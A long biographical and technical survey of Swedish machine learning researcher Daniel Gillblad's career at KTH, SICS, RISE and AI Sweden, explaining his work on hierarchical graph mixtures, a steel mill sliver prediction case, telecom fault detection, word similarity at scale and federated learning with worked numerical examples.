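# Daniel Gillblad: career and research from KTH and SICS to AI Sweden and Recorded Future

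## Doctoral training and early research, 1999 to 2008

Daniel Gillblad is a Swedish machine learning researcher. He received a master's degree in 1999 and a doctorate in 2008 from KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. By 2001 he was working at SICS, the Swedish Institute of Computer Science, and after his doctorate he led research there and at its successor, RISE, Research Institutes of Sweden. His 2015 seminar slides, *Big Data and Analytics*, still listed SICS as his affiliation. From about 2019 he helped lead AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, and he directed CHAIR, the Chalmers AI Research Centre in Gothenburg. His profile in The Official Board, a company directory, was last updated in April 2026 and lists him as Chief of Artificial Intelligence at Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company.

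Gillblad's master's degree was in electrical engineering. It is unclear exactly when he moved from KTH, a technical university, to SICS, a research institute in the Stockholm suburb of Kista. *Dependency derivation in industrial process data* (2001), which he wrote with Anders Holst, already lists both of them at SICS. Holst was his main co-author in these years. Gillblad's page on dblp, an online computer science bibliography, lists only three items from 2008 or earlier: the 2001 paper, a 2005 paper with Holst and Björn Levin, and his doctoral thesis. That count probably understates his work, since it omits a magazine article in which he and Holst describe a project for a steel mill.

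### The analyst who does not know the plant

Gillblad's thesis, *On practical machine learning and data analysis* (2008), addressed the large amount of manual work that each application of data-driven methods requires. He wrote that these methods can make companies much more productive, but that the cost and complexity often overwhelm them. The work often falls to an experienced analyst who knows little about the application area.

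In his lecture slides from the same year, *Aspects of practical application of ANN* (artificial neural networks), Holst put preparation at more than 90% of a project's time. He included everything before the modelling, which meant understanding the problem, getting relevant data, cleaning them and finding a good way to represent them. One slide shows a table of process readings, most of them from the same dozen seconds of an August day in 2002. The first column runs 12.2825, 12.2824 and then 1.22823, which has a misplaced decimal point. Two timestamps read 17 November 1858, the zero date of some computer clocks. A column of measurements contains the value -999.0 three times, presumably a code for a missing reading, and the free-text notes contain the Swedish word for cooling both in full and abbreviated. An analyst can repair most of this in an afternoon with help from someone at the plant,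 but without that help it is hard even to know which oddities are errors.

As a remedy, Gillblad presented a methodology for data preparation and a software library for quick analysis, prototyping and deployment. His remedy also included Hierarchical Graph Mixtures, a family of statistical models he had developed with Holst at SICS.

### Hierarchical Graph Mixtures

The framework combines two older kinds of probability model. A mixture model describes data as a weighted sum of simpler distributions, one for each group of cases:

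P(x) = Σ w_k P_k(x)

Here x is one record (for example, all the measurements on one steel coil), P_k is the distribution of records within group k, and w_k is the share of records in group k. The weights w_k add up to 1.

In an invented example, a mill makes two types of steel. Type A is 75% of output and gives a high reading on some sensor 10% of the time; type B is 25% of output and gives a high reading 50% of the time. The overall chance of a high reading is 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.20. Type B contributes 0.125 of that, so a high reading raises the probability that a coil is type B from 25% to 0.125 / 0.20, or 62.5%.

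A graphical model divides the problem by attribute instead of by case. It describes many variables as a product of factors, each of which covers only a few of them. With three attributes, where the first is linked to the second and the second to the third, the product is

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁, x₂) P(x₂, x₃) / P(x₂)

No factor covers all three attributes at once. The factorization assumes that once x₂ is known, x₁ adds no information about x₃. A complete probability table for 270 yes/no attributes would need about 2 × 10⁸¹ numbers, but 539 are enough if each attribute depends directly on at most one other.

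Gillblad and Holst put these two models inside each other. A second sensor in the invented mill shows why this is useful. It behaves just like the first, and within each steel type the two sensors are independent. The chance that both read high is then 0.75 × 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.07. Ignoring the steel types and multiplying the overall rates gives 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, which is far too low. A sum of simple products can therefore express a dependency that a single simple product misses. The analyst can also see that the sensors move together because both respond to the type of steel.

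In *A Framework for Efficient Statistical Modelling*, Gillblad and Holst explained that a mixture splits the records in a data table into groups and a graphical model splits the attributes into groups, so a hierarchy of both can divide the table in almost any pattern. A component of a mixture can be a graphical model, and a factor in that graphical model can be another mixture. Different clusters of records can therefore have different dependency structures.

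This is workable because Gillblad and Holst wrote every operation on mixtures and graphs so that it does not depend on the form of the underlying distributions. The code for a mixture has to get a probability for a record from each component and be able to refit the components, and it works the same way whether a component is a bell curve or a graph with 270 attributes.

The analyst still decides by hand where to put sums and products in the hierarchy. The rest comes from the data, including the links in each graph and the division of records into groups. When a record's group is unknown, the usual technique is to count the record partly in each group. For example, a coil of unknown type with one high reading would count as 0.625 of a type B coil and 0.375 of a type A coil. The analyst's program re-estimates both types from these fractions, recalculates the fractions, and repeats until the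 numbers stabilize.

Dividing the records this way leaves fewer in each group. Suppose a group contains four coils, none of which gave a high reading. The observed frequency of high readings is zero, and multiplying by zero makes the whole product zero. Any future coil with a high reading would then have zero estimated probability of belonging to the group, however well its other measurements fitted.

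Bayesian estimation avoids this by starting from a prior, a provisional belief, and adjusting it with the data. If the analyst gives the overall rate of 20% the weight of ten imaginary coils, the estimate for the small group becomes (0 + 2) / (4 + 10), about 14%. In a group of 4,000 coils with 400 high readings, the same prior hardly matters, since 402 / 4,010 is 10.02%, against an observed 10%. Gillblad and Holst estimated all parameters this way for stability. In his thesis, Gillblad gave two reasons for the Bayesian approach: it lets an analyst encode prior knowledge, and it makes the models usable when data are few. The first partly addresses the problem of an analyst who does not know the plant, because people who do know it can contribute their knowledge through the prior. But a bad prior does damage when data are few, because the estimate then comes mostly from the prior, as the 14%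 for the group of four coils does.

### The steel mill in Avesta

The main worked case is Outokumpu Stainless's hot rolling mill in Avesta. The company wanted to know which steel coils were at risk of slivers, a kind of surface damage. The analysis covered about 270 attributes, some continuous and some discrete. Steel types differed a good deal in how easily they developed slivers.

Gillblad and Holst built the model in four layers:

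- At the top, a mixture has one component for coils with slivers and one for coils without.
- Within each of these, a second mixture has one component for each of eight steel types.
- Within each steel type, a graphical model covers the 270 attributes.
- Where the graph links a continuous attribute to a discrete one, the factor for that pair is itself a small mixture.

To assess a new coil, an analyst calculates how probable its measurements are under the sliver component and under the other component, weights the two probabilities by how common slivers are, and compares them. This is the same calculation that gave 62.5% for type B, with a much larger P_k. The second layer prevents the model from treating a measurement that is normal for one steel type as a warning sign only because it is unusual for the others.

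Two outcomes and eight steel types require sixteen separate graphical models. Even if every attribute were a yes/no question and every graph as sparse as the one above, there would be 8,624 numbers to estimate, and the eight models for coils with slivers would have only those damaged coils to learn from. A method that looks only for the boundary between good and bad coils is arguably a more direct way to answer a yes/no question, because it does not have to describe how all 270 attributes vary. But the fuller description makes it possible to handle coils with missing measurements and to see which attributes are related. For an analyst who is still trying to understand the process, seeing those relationships may be worth as much as the prediction.

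Gillblad and Holst reported that the model improved the accuracy of identifying at-risk coils twenty-fold. Their short article gives neither the baseline for that comparison nor the design of the test, so the figure is hard to interpret. It more likely refers to the hit rate, the share of flagged coils that developed slivers, than to the share of all coils classified correctly. If it meant the share classified correctly, the earlier method could have been right about one coil in twenty at most, and for a rare fault a rule that never predicts damage would do far better. If, say, 2% of all coils developed slivers and 40% of the coils that the model flagged did, the model's hit rate would be twenty times that of picking coils at random. That would be useful to a mill, but it would not show how many damaged coils the model failed to flag, or whether the mill's own staff had been picking at random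 before.

Holst's slides give a reason to be careful with any such number, including his own. He told his audience that however hard one tries to avoid it, "you will always get too optimistic validation results". His list of ways to guarantee overtraining (fitting a model so closely to old cases that it fails on new ones) includes using too few samples, using too complicated a model, and testing several models on the same validation set. He also held that the exact choice of method is usually not critical, and that a simple model may be enough once the data are in a reasonable form. The Avesta model, a mixture of mixtures of graphs of mixtures, is far from simple, but it is compatible with this view if most of its gain came from the layers that encode facts about the mill. The most important of these is the split by steel type, which is as much a choice of representation as of method. Testing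 a simple model with the same split would have settled the question, but the article reports no such test.

The case also does not seem to have become a well-known precedent in the industry. *Find patterns in new data flows*, a page from the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova, describes a later project that ran from March 2017 to July 2018 with 1.5 million kronor from the agency. The project's participants wrote that the Swedish metal industry had seen few or no examples of the benefits of new uses of data. They set out to provide one, and reported that machine learning can identify the causes of quality deficiencies.

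### Dependencies between time series

The 2001 paper was about how to find which attributes depend on which, something an analyst must know before drawing a graph of 270 attributes. Most measurements in industrial processes arrive as time series, and a graph of their dependencies can help engineers understand the process, improve it, and choose which variables a model needs.

*Detecting Data Stream Dependencies on High Dimensional Data* points out that the usual measure, Pearson's correlation coefficient, suits only linear relationships. If one variable is -1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and a second is its square, the first completely determines the second, yet their correlation is zero. Mutual information does detect such dependencies. It measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. In this example it is 0.92 bits, which is all the uncertainty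 about the square.

Time series add another difficulty because successive readings resemble each other. If a valve is either open or closed and keeps its position from one reading to the next 99% of the time, a thousand readings contain only about ten changes. If an unrelated valve elsewhere in the plant changes just as rarely, the two can easily agree for hundreds of readings by chance. An analyst who treats those readings as independent observations will find a strong relationship where none exists.

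Gillblad and Holst therefore derived a measure from the mutual information rate. In standard notation it is

h(X) + h(Y) − h(X, Y)

where h is the entropy rate: the average amount of new information in each reading for someone who already knows all the earlier ones. The sluggish valve has an entropy rate of about 0.08 bits per reading, although a single reading on its own carries a full bit. Whatever a series merely repeats from its own past drops out of the calculation, and only shared news counts. Since the definition covers whole sequences, it can also register an effect that arrives late, which matters in a plant where material takes minutes to travel from one sensor to the next. In practice nobody can condition on an unlimited past, so any working version has to approximate, and the quality of the approximation limits what the measure can find. Gillblad and Holst tried theirs on synthetic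 and on real data. Synthetic data are the more informative check here, because the experimenter knows which dependencies are really there.

### Diagnosis, simulators, demand and fraud

In the thesis, Gillblad also applied statistical models to step-by-step diagnosis. A technician with a faulty machine does not have every measurement at the start. She makes one observation and uses it to decide what to check next. Some common methods are poorly suited to this, because a decision tree uses its inputs in a fixed order and a standard neural network needs them all at once. With a probability model, she can leave out whatever is still unknown and update the rest. In the invented mill, one high reading raises the probability of type B from 25% to 62.5%, and a second raises it to 89%.

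The model can also help the technician choose the next check. One common rule is to pick the observation that would reduce uncertainty most on average. In the invented mill, a first sensor reading would lower the uncertainty about the steel type from 0.81 to 0.69 bits. If another test at the same cost were expected to lower it further, the technician should run that test first.

Gillblad stressed the harder problem that a newly installed system has almost no history of faults to learn from. He showed how to use the limited background information available so that the diagnosis system works from the beginning, and then train it on real cases as they come in, as in the smaller example of the ten imaginary coils.

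The 2005 paper *Emulating Process Simulators with Learning Systems*, which Gillblad wrote with Holst and Levin, concerned how engineers can search for the best process settings when each run of their simulator is slow. They can run the simulator on a sample of settings, train a model on the results, and search the model instead. In a hypothetical case where each run takes ten minutes, trying 100,000 settings in the simulator would take almost two years. A thousand runs to train a model would take a week, and if the model then needed a millisecond per setting, it could try all 100,000 in less than two minutes.

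Holst complained in his slides that data samples are always too few, but with a simulator the analyst can generate as many clean ones as time allows. Searching for the best of 100,000 predictions, however, tends to pick settings where the model's errors make the results look better than they are, particularly far from the training examples. It is therefore sensible to finish by running the real simulator on the most promising candidates. Even then, the engineer has found the best settings for the simulator, and how well they suit the plant depends on how accurately the simulator represents it.

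Two more applications in the thesis come from outside heavy industry. One is predicting demand for supply chain management, where a company has to decide how much to stock before it knows how much it will sell. A probability distribution is more useful here than a single number, because running out and overstocking rarely cost the same. The other is detecting fraud in a media-on-demand system, from which customers order films or other media. Gillblad treated this both as classification and as anomaly detection. Classification works as it did for the steel coils and needs past examples of fraud. Anomaly detection needs only a model of ordinary use, and flags any record to which the model gives a very low probability. This can catch new kinds of fraud, but it can also flag honest customers with unusual habits.

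## Research and laboratory leadership at SICS and RISE, 2009 to 2020

After his doctorate, Gillblad turned from industrial processes to telecom networks and very large data sets, and he began managing other researchers. dblp lists 27 of his publications from 2009 to 2019, and well over half concern telecom networks or cloud services. He is first author of only two, from 2009 and 2011, as is common for someone who leads a research group.

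### The laboratory and the merger into RISE

When AI Sweden (2020) announced his appointment, it said he had spent 18 years at SICS as a researcher, research leader and lab manager. It said this period ended in 2018, when SICS joined RISE and he became RISE's head of research for AI. He would therefore have started in 2000, which is consistent with the SICS affiliation on his 2001 paper. The 18 years would include most or all of his doctoral work.

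The date of the merger is less certain, because KTH's notice *We are hiring!* (February 2017) already used the name "RISE SICS". Perhaps SICS took the new name first and kept some independence until 2018. If Gillblad changed posts in 2017 instead, counting back 18 years would put his start in 1999, the year of his master's degree, so the count is plausible either way.

The notice advertised a research job in the DNA (Decisions, Networks and Analytics) lab. Gillblad was its director by October 2015, according to EIT Digital's *Get the latest news on data analytics* (2015), a programme for a half-day SICS seminar. He gave the introduction at the seminar, and Holst spoke about machine learning. It is unclear when Gillblad took charge of the lab or how many people worked there. In slides from the same year, he listed network analytics, vehicles and transport, and e-health as applications of SICS's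 data research. He left RISE in December 2020, after dividing his time between it and AI Sweden.

### Fault detection in telecom networks

Gillblad wrote much of his network research with Rebecca Steinert. In her doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Fault Management in Networked Systems*, Steinert (2014) explained that operators mostly managed their networks centrally, with fixed rules, automated scripts and manual repairs. This worked for mid-sized networks that changed little, but she expected the next generation to be too large and variable for it. She proposed highly decentralised algorithms that keep statistical models of the network and adjust themselves as conditions change. The thesis presents six, for tasks that include detecting faults, noticing changes in a link and tracing a failure to its cause.

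A statistical model can adjust an alarm to how often each network link loses replies, as an invented example shows. A node checks on its neighbour by sending a short message, called a probe, and waiting for a reply. Healthy links lose some replies too, so one missing reply is weak evidence of a fault. Suppose the operator accepts a 1 in 1,000 risk that a healthy neighbour triggers an alarm. A link that loses 1% of replies then needs two misses in a row, one that loses 10% needs three, and one that loses 30% needs six. A fixed rule of three misses would be needlessly slow on the first link, and on the last a healthy neighbour would fail the test 2.7% of the time.

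With a probabilistic method, the operator can choose the acceptable risk once and let each node work out its own threshold. Steinert called this controllable detection performance. Her models rely largely on Bayesian estimation, as Gillblad's thesis did, and need little memory. To estimate a loss rate, for example, a node only has to store the number of probes sent and replies received. The same estimate can serve for monitoring, detecting faults and deciding how often to send probes.

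The thresholds in the example depend on losses being independent. During congestion a link may lose many replies together, which makes six misses in a row much more common than calculated. One node also cannot tell a dead neighbour from a broken link, so even in a decentralised method it has to ask other nodes whether they can still reach the neighbour.

Gillblad co-wrote four related papers with Per Kreuger, who was the first author. Two, from 2012 and 2013, are about how a mobile network locates a phone without manual configuration, and the other two, from 2015 and 2018, are about how radio networks can balance their load.

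### Predicting video quality from server statistics

A network can be free of faults and still give its users poor service. Operators usually can't measure what viewers of a video see, because they have no access to the viewers' devices. In *Predicting real-time service-level metrics from device statistics*, Yanggratoke, Ahmed and colleagues (2015) tried to infer the quality of a service from statistics about the machines that run it. Rerngvit Yanggratoke was at KTH, and his co-authors included Gillblad, Rolf Stadler of KTH and researchers at Ericsson.

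The method needs a training period in which the researchers record server statistics, such as processor load, at the same moments as a measurement at the client, such as the number of video frames displayed per second. A regression method then fits a function that predicts the client measurement from the server statistics. In a much simplified example, the client might show 25 frames per second until the processor load reaches 60%, and one frame fewer for every five percentage points above that. A load of 85% would then predict 20 frames per second. Once the function is fitted, the operator no longer needs measurements from the client.

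A follow-up, *Predicting service metrics for cluster-based services using real-time analytics* (2015), applied this to a video streaming service on a cluster of servers. The researchers reported accurate predictions in real time, and found that using fewer statistics made them significantly more accurate and faster to compute. This can improve accuracy because irrelevant statistics may seem useful by chance. If 1,000 of them go through a test that wrongly accepts 1%, about ten will pass, and a model that relies on those ten will do worse on new data. The system also learned online, updating the model as measurements arrived instead of retraining it from the beginning. A later version, described in *A service-agnostic method for predicting service metrics in real time* (Yanggratoke, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018), added statistics from the network to those from the servers.

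They called the method service-agnostic because its inputs come from the operating system, not the service. An operator could therefore collect the same inputs for a different service, but would still need client measurements to train a new model, because that service may respond differently to the same load. The experiments also took place on a testbed, whereas in ordinary use a bad wireless connection in a viewer's home would ruin the picture with little effect on the server's processor load.

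### Similar objects from shared contexts

Gillblad's work with Olof Görnerup and Theodore Vasiloudis was more general. Their 2015 paper *Knowing an Object by the Company It Keeps*, with Görnerup as first author, took the linguist J. R. Firth's idea that the words around a word reveal its meaning and applied it to any kind of object. Under this approach, two artists are similar if listeners play the same artists after them, and two people are similar if they have the same friends. Görnerup and Vasiloudis later explained this as exchangeability, meaning that a sentence should still make sense if a similar word replaces one of its words.

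The method starts from a correlation graph, a network in which each link has a weight for how strongly one object relates to another. For words, the weight from i to k is the probability that a word picked at random from the surroundings of i is k. All the weights from i together form its context. The similarity of two objects i and j is

σ(i, j) = 1 − Σ_k |ρ(i, k) − ρ(j, k)| / (Σ_k |ρ(i, k)| + Σ_k |ρ(j, k)|)

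where ρ(i, k) is the weight from i to k. The result is 1 for identical contexts and 0 for contexts with nothing in common.

Suppose the words near "laptop" are "new" (40%), "my" (30%) and "screen" (30%), and those near "tablet" are "new" (30%), "my" (30%) and "pill" (40%). The differences are 0.1, 0, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 0.8. Each context has a total weight of 1, so the similarity is 1 − 0.8/2 = 0.6.

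The formula is easy to apply to one pair, but the largest test had 706,108 words and so about 249 billion pairs. Görnerup and colleagues reduced the work with a procedure that compares only objects with a shared neighbour, since all other pairs have a similarity of zero:

1. Remove links with very low weights, and limit how many links may point to any one object, keeping the strongest.
2. For each object, add up its original weights and the weights that step 1 removed.
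3. Go through the neighbours one at a time. For each neighbour k, take every pair of objects that both link to it and calculate |ρ(i, k) − ρ(j, k)| − |ρ(i, k)| − |ρ(j, k)|.
4. For each pair, add up these terms and the two objects' total weights. This gives the sum of differences in the formula, and from it the similarity.
5. Group the objects that are similar enough to each other.

For "laptop" and "tablet", step 3 gives −0.6 for "new" and −0.6 for "my". Adding the total weight of 2 gives 0.8, as before, without using "screen" or "pill".

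The limit in step 1 matters because of very common words. If 100,000 words link to "the", step 3 would process about five billion pairs for that one neighbour. With a limit of 200 links, it processes at most 19,900. Removing links introduces an error, but the program can calculate the maximum error from the removed weights. If "laptop" and "tablet" each lost 0.1 of their weight, the program would underestimate their similarity by at most 0.2/2, or 0.1, and would never overestimate it.

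To group the objects, the program gives each one its own number. Each object then takes the lowest number among its sufficiently similar neighbours, and this repeats until nothing changes. The researchers chose this rule for its simplicity, but it can form chains. If "tablet" is close to both "laptop" and "pill", all three can end up in one group even though a laptop has little to do with a pill. Görnerup and Vasiloudis listed support for objects with several meanings as a planned improvement.

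The largest test used the English part of Google Books, with 361 billion words and other tokens. Runs on a cluster of eight rented machines took an average of 238 seconds with a limit of 100 links, 584 seconds with 200 and 1,564 seconds with 400. This was fast for 2015, when established general methods such as SimRank were too slow for graphs of this size.

To check quality, the researchers used WS-353, a list of 353 word pairs that people had graded for how closely they are related. Their graph contained 60% of the pairs, and for those pairs the rank correlation with the human grades was 0.76, where 1 would mean the same order. The best methods of the time reached 0.81 on the whole list, but Görnerup and colleagues acknowledged that the two numbers are not directly comparable, because their method gives no score to pairs it finds unrelated. A more useful comparison may be with the annotators,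 whose individual grades also had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of the others.

The error bounds are less reassuring. On Google Books, the average bound was above 0.6 for every limit tested, and similarity ranges from 0 to 1. The bounds therefore rule out only large errors, although the actual errors may have been much smaller. The case for the method depends mainly on the comparison with human grades and on whether the groups make sense.

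The program grouped "violin", "cello" and "piano" together using almost a billion words of online news. It also grouped "warmer" with "colder", which is correct by its definition because opposites occur in similar contexts, but would be unhelpful in a thesaurus. Using about 19 million track plays by 992 users of the music service Last.fm, it formed groups that correspond to classical music, reggae and hip-hop.

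The third test used codons, the 64 three-letter units of DNA that code for amino acids. The program received only data on how often one codon replaces another in evolution. It tended to group codons for the same amino acid, reproducing much of the genetic code. But the researchers noted that these groups were already present in the original correlation graph. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the method preserves known structure than that it can find hidden structure.

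The laboratory put the code online as *concepts*, under sics-dna. In 2017 the three published an extended version of the paper, *Domain-agnostic discovery of similarities and concepts at scale*, with funding from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research and the Knowledge Foundation. Görnerup and Gillblad returned to the subject in a 2018 paper on finding similar words in a continuous stream of text.

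### Event logs and Learning Machines

Companies often want to reconstruct how a process works from a log of events. This is fairly easy if each event has a case number, but in two papers from 2009, Diogo R. Ferreira and Gillblad considered logs without case numbers. If two orders each go through "register", "check" and "ship", the log may read register, register, check, check, ship, ship. Someone who counts which event follows which would conclude that a registration often leads to another, although this never happens within one order.

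Separating the orders would reveal the process, but it is easier to do if the process is already known. A standard solution is to guess one, estimate the other from it and repeat, much as Gillblad had done in his thesis with steel coils of unknown type. The second paper, which Steinert also co-wrote, treats the log as a random interleaving of Markov models, in which the next event in a case depends only on the current one.

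In his 2015 slides, Gillblad described "Learning Machines", a broader effort at SICS, as developing analytics and systems on real data and use cases. He and Magnus Boman had used the term in a 2014 paper on computational epidemiology, and in 2018 they wrote a general paper called *Learning Machines* with Magnus Sahlgren and Görnerup. In 2019 the four joined Viktor Kaldo and others in a paper on learning machines for psychological treatment over the internet.

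### Doctoral students

Gillblad supervised at least one doctoral student. In *Scalable Machine Learning through Approximation and Distributed Computing*, Vasiloudis (2019) thanked him as his industrial supervisor and lab manager, and named Holst, Henrik Boström and Seif Haridi as his academic supervisors. KTH's notice of the defence lists only Holst. The thesis includes the two similarity papers, for which Vasiloudis designed and implemented the scalable algorithm. He also applied it to labelled images.

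It is less clear whether Gillblad supervised Steinert. He wrote seven papers with her before her 2014 thesis, and a search for his name on dissertations.se (*Search for dissertations about*) returns the thesis, but neither fact establishes that he did. She stayed in the field, and AMLD's conference profile, *Rebecca Steinert*, lists her as head of the Network Intelligence group at RISE.

### Explaining big data at the central bank

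In 2015 Gillblad gave a talk on big data at the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank. He began with the hardware, explaining that 10,000 machines can read data 10,000 times faster than one. The machines can be ordinary, but because so many are needed, the system must tolerate failures. If each machine broke down once every three years, a cluster of 10,000 would have about nine breakdowns a day.

He used word counting to show how to divide the work among machines. Each machine counts the words in its own part of the text, and the system adds up the counts for each word. He showed the program in an older system, where it filled most of a slide, and then in Spark, a newer one, where it took a few lines. He labelled a more realistic Spark program "Incomprehensible example", and told the audience that such tools gave fantastic productivity in the right hands but were still hard to use for advanced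 analysis.

Gillblad was enthusiastic about data but wary of the claims then common about it. One of his slides had the slogan that more data trumps better algorithms. Another listed four beliefs that the journalist Tim Harford had criticised in the *Financial Times*, including that correlation makes it unnecessary to ask about causes and that complete data make sampling obsolete. Gillblad wrote that practitioners do not necessarily believe these, "and neither should you". He warned about biased samples and biased analysts, and presented a workflow of collecting, cleaning, representing, modelling and validating data that he considered not fundamentally different from before. A larger sample reduces random error but not bias, so one can learn little about people who use one mobile operator from a million records of another operator's customers.

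He also discussed privacy, using the example of phone network data that show how people move. Such data can help with planning roads or managing a crisis, but they are large and sensitive, and people may be identifiable even after a company has removed their names. Many public uses require data from several organisations. Gillblad said that gathering all the data in one place was technically feasible but politically hard. If the data stayed where they were, he saw the political problems as solvable, though the technical work would be difficult.

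Gillblad's advice was "Distribute models, not data". A simple model loses no accuracy this way. If one operator finds that 200 of 1,000 trips cross a certain bridge and another finds 90 of 300, they can exchange just those four numbers and get 290 of 1,300, or 22.3%, the same result as pooling every record. But to train a model with millions of interdependent parameters, the participants have to exchange updates many times. Much of his research from 2020 onwards was about how to do this.

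## Published research, 2020 to 2024

In federated learning, many devices or organisations train a shared model while keeping their own data. A central server sends out the current model, each participant (a client) trains it on its own records, and the server averages the results. The usual method, federated averaging, gives more weight to larger datasets. If a hospital with 300 patients gets 2.0 for a parameter and one with 100 patients gets 4.0, the new value is 0.75 × 2.0 + 0.25 × 4.0 = 2.5. Decentralised learning has no server, and the participants exchange models directly. This suits organisations that cannot find a third party they all trust.

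dblp lists seven works by Gillblad from these years, counting a preprint and its conference version as one. Four are about learning from data that are private or that nobody can pool. He is first author of none and last author of four, a place that often goes to a senior colleague. Four of the five papers on methods give the first author as the contact, so the first authors probably did most of the hands-on work. The list dates from October 2024 and ends with the conference version of a 2023 paper. Gillblad does not seem to have posted any preprints since.

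### Replacing a private attribute

Sometimes an organisation wants to share the data themselves, but not everything in them. Martinsson, Listo Zec and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial representation learning for synthetic replacement of private attributes*, tried to hide one attribute of a photographed face, such as whether the person is smiling, and leave the rest alone. Their method has two steps:

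1. A network called the filter alters the image to hide the attribute. An adversary, a second network, tries to recover it, and the filter trains to leave the adversary as uncertain as possible.
2. A network called the generator takes a random new value, smiling or not smiling with equal probability, and adds it to the filtered image. It trains against another network that learns to tell generated images from real ones.

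In symbols, the published image is

x″ = g(f(x, z₁), s′, z₂)

where x is the original, f the filter, g the generator, s′ the random new value, and z₁ and z₂ random noise. A limit ε on distortion controls how far the image may change.

The filter is designed to make the adversary uncertain rather than wrong, because reliably wrong answers are still informative. If the adversary is wrong 90% of the time, anyone who knows this can reverse its answers and be right 90% of the time.

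The baseline was an earlier method that uses only a filter. Filtering alone can leave an image that is obviously censored, and an adversary can learn to detect any remaining traces of the smile. Adding a randomly chosen smile or neutral mouth covers those traces with an expression unrelated to the original one.

Replacement without removal has a different weakness. If the generator retouches a picture only when the random value differs from the true one, an adversary that can detect retouching can tell that an untouched smile is real and that a retouched smile was originally a neutral face. The filter makes every picture partly synthetic, so detecting synthetic content no longer helps the adversary.

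Martinsson and his co-authors tested the method on CelebA, a set of 202,599 face images with labels for 40 attributes. For each version they trained a new adversary on censored images with their true labels, and then measured how often it recovered the truth from unfamiliar images. For smiling, where guessing would get about 50%, the results were:

| Version | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 |
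|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 89.3% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Generator only | 90.7% | 91.2% | 91.5% | 78.7% |
| Both | 88.7% | 85.9% | 83.2% | 54.1% |

The combination was best at every limit, but it gave little protection until the images changed considerably. At the same level of privacy, it generally preserved more information about other attributes than the filter alone.

A weak test can be misleading. At the strictest limit, an ordinary smile detector read the random new value 82.4% of the time, which suggested that the disguise had worked, but the trained adversary still recovered the true value 88.7% of the time. Martinsson and colleagues found the same problem with StarGAN, a standard tool for editing faces. Its images looked convincing to people, but adversaries recovered the true value from about 90% of them.

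Some attributes are also hard to separate. In CelebA, lipstick correlates strongly with gender, so hiding all evidence of lipstick means hiding gender too. The figures only measure protection against the adversaries in the experiment. A better adversary might recover more, and the method offers no mathematical guarantee that it won't.

### A global model, a specialist and a gate

Federated averaging struggles when clients have very different data. A shared keyboard model, for example, may suit the average writer and few actual ones. A model that trains only on one person's messages fits that person better but has little to learn from. Listo Zec, Mogren and colleagues (2020), in *Specialized federated learning using a mixture of experts*, gave each client both kinds of model and a gate that decides how far to trust each:

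ŷ = h(x) f_s(x) + (1 − h(x)) f_g(x)

Here x is the input, f_s the local specialist, f_g the global model and h(x) the gate's weight on the specialist, between 0 and 1. If the specialist gives a class a probability of 0.9, the global model gives it 0.5 and the weight is 0.75, the prediction is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. The weights in the mixture models of Gillblad's thesis were fixed shares of the data, but this gate calculates a new weight for each input, so a client can rely on its specialist for familiar cases and on the global model for unusual ones.

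Training begins with federated averaging, which produces the global model. Each client then trains a copy of it on its own data to make the specialist. Finally, the client trains the gate and specialist together while keeping the global model fixed, which preserves that model's general knowledge.

A client can also split its data into a part that it shares indirectly and a part that it withholds. Only the shared part contributes to the global model, while the specialist and gate learn from both. A hospital could withhold all its records and still receive the global model, and nothing derived from those records would leave the hospital. This protects data better than ordinary federated learning, in which a server can sometimes reconstruct properties of the data from a client's updates. But the approach depends on other clients contributing, since a client that withholds everything benefits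 from the global model without improving it.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and AG News (news articles on four topics). The researchers simulated clients with 100 training examples each and varied how much of each client's data came from its two main classes. They compared the mixture with federated averaging, purely local training, and a global model fine-tuned on each client's data. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on test images with the same mix of classes as the client's own data was:

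| Share from two main classes | Global | Local | Fine-tuned | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43.3% | 23.4% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| 60% | 30.1% | 42.2% | 51.0% | 50.6% |
| 100% | 13.6% | 77.0% | 78.3% | 78.6% |

The high scores in the last row partly reflect an easier task, since those clients have only two classes to tell apart. Across all three datasets, the mixture beat fine-tuning in 9 of 15 such comparisons, which is close to a tie.

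The method's advantage was in retaining what the global model had learned. On test sets with every class equally represented, it beat fine-tuning in 14 of 15 comparisons, by at most 3.4 percentage points. Four of those are hard to interpret because every method scored below 11% on AG News, where random guessing among the four topics should score 25%.

Listo Zec and colleagues also tested the opt-out on CIFAR-10. When 95 of 100 clients withheld their data, only 500 images contributed to the global model, but the mixture still matched fine-tuning on clients' own data and beat it on balanced data. They studied only differences in how common each class is across clients, not differences in what the same class looks like, which can arise when two hospitals use different scanners.

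### Several shared models

In *Adaptive Expert Models for Personalization in Federated Learning* (2022), Isaksson, Listo Zec and colleagues gave the gate more models to combine. Martin Isaksson was at Ericsson and KTH, and his co-authors included Šarūnas Girdzijauskas of KTH and RISE. Their method started from IFCA, an existing method in which the server keeps several shared models and each client trains the one that currently fits its data best. In IFCA, a model that gets ahead by chance attracts more clients and improves further, while others hardly develop.

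They solved this by having clients sometimes pick a model at random, about a third of the time in the main CIFAR-10 experiment. This made more of the models useful, and each client's gate combined all the models with a local specialist. When all clients had similar data, the random choices raised the mixture's accuracy from 57.7% to 72.4%.

In the most uneven case, with two classes per client, the mixture reached 90.8%, compared with 61.0% for IFCA and 86.4% for local training. This is the paper's headline result, but simply fine-tuning the best shared model reached 91.1%. The mixture's advantage was clearer in intermediate cases. When 60% of each client's images came from two classes, it reached 75.2%, compared with 72.5% for fine-tuning.

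The method requires more communication because the server sends every shared model to each selected client, six in these tests instead of one. Random choice also worked less well when groups of clients differed in how their images were rotated. In that case, the method needed more shared models than IFCA to reach the same accuracy, and Isaksson and colleagues called for better ways of exploring.

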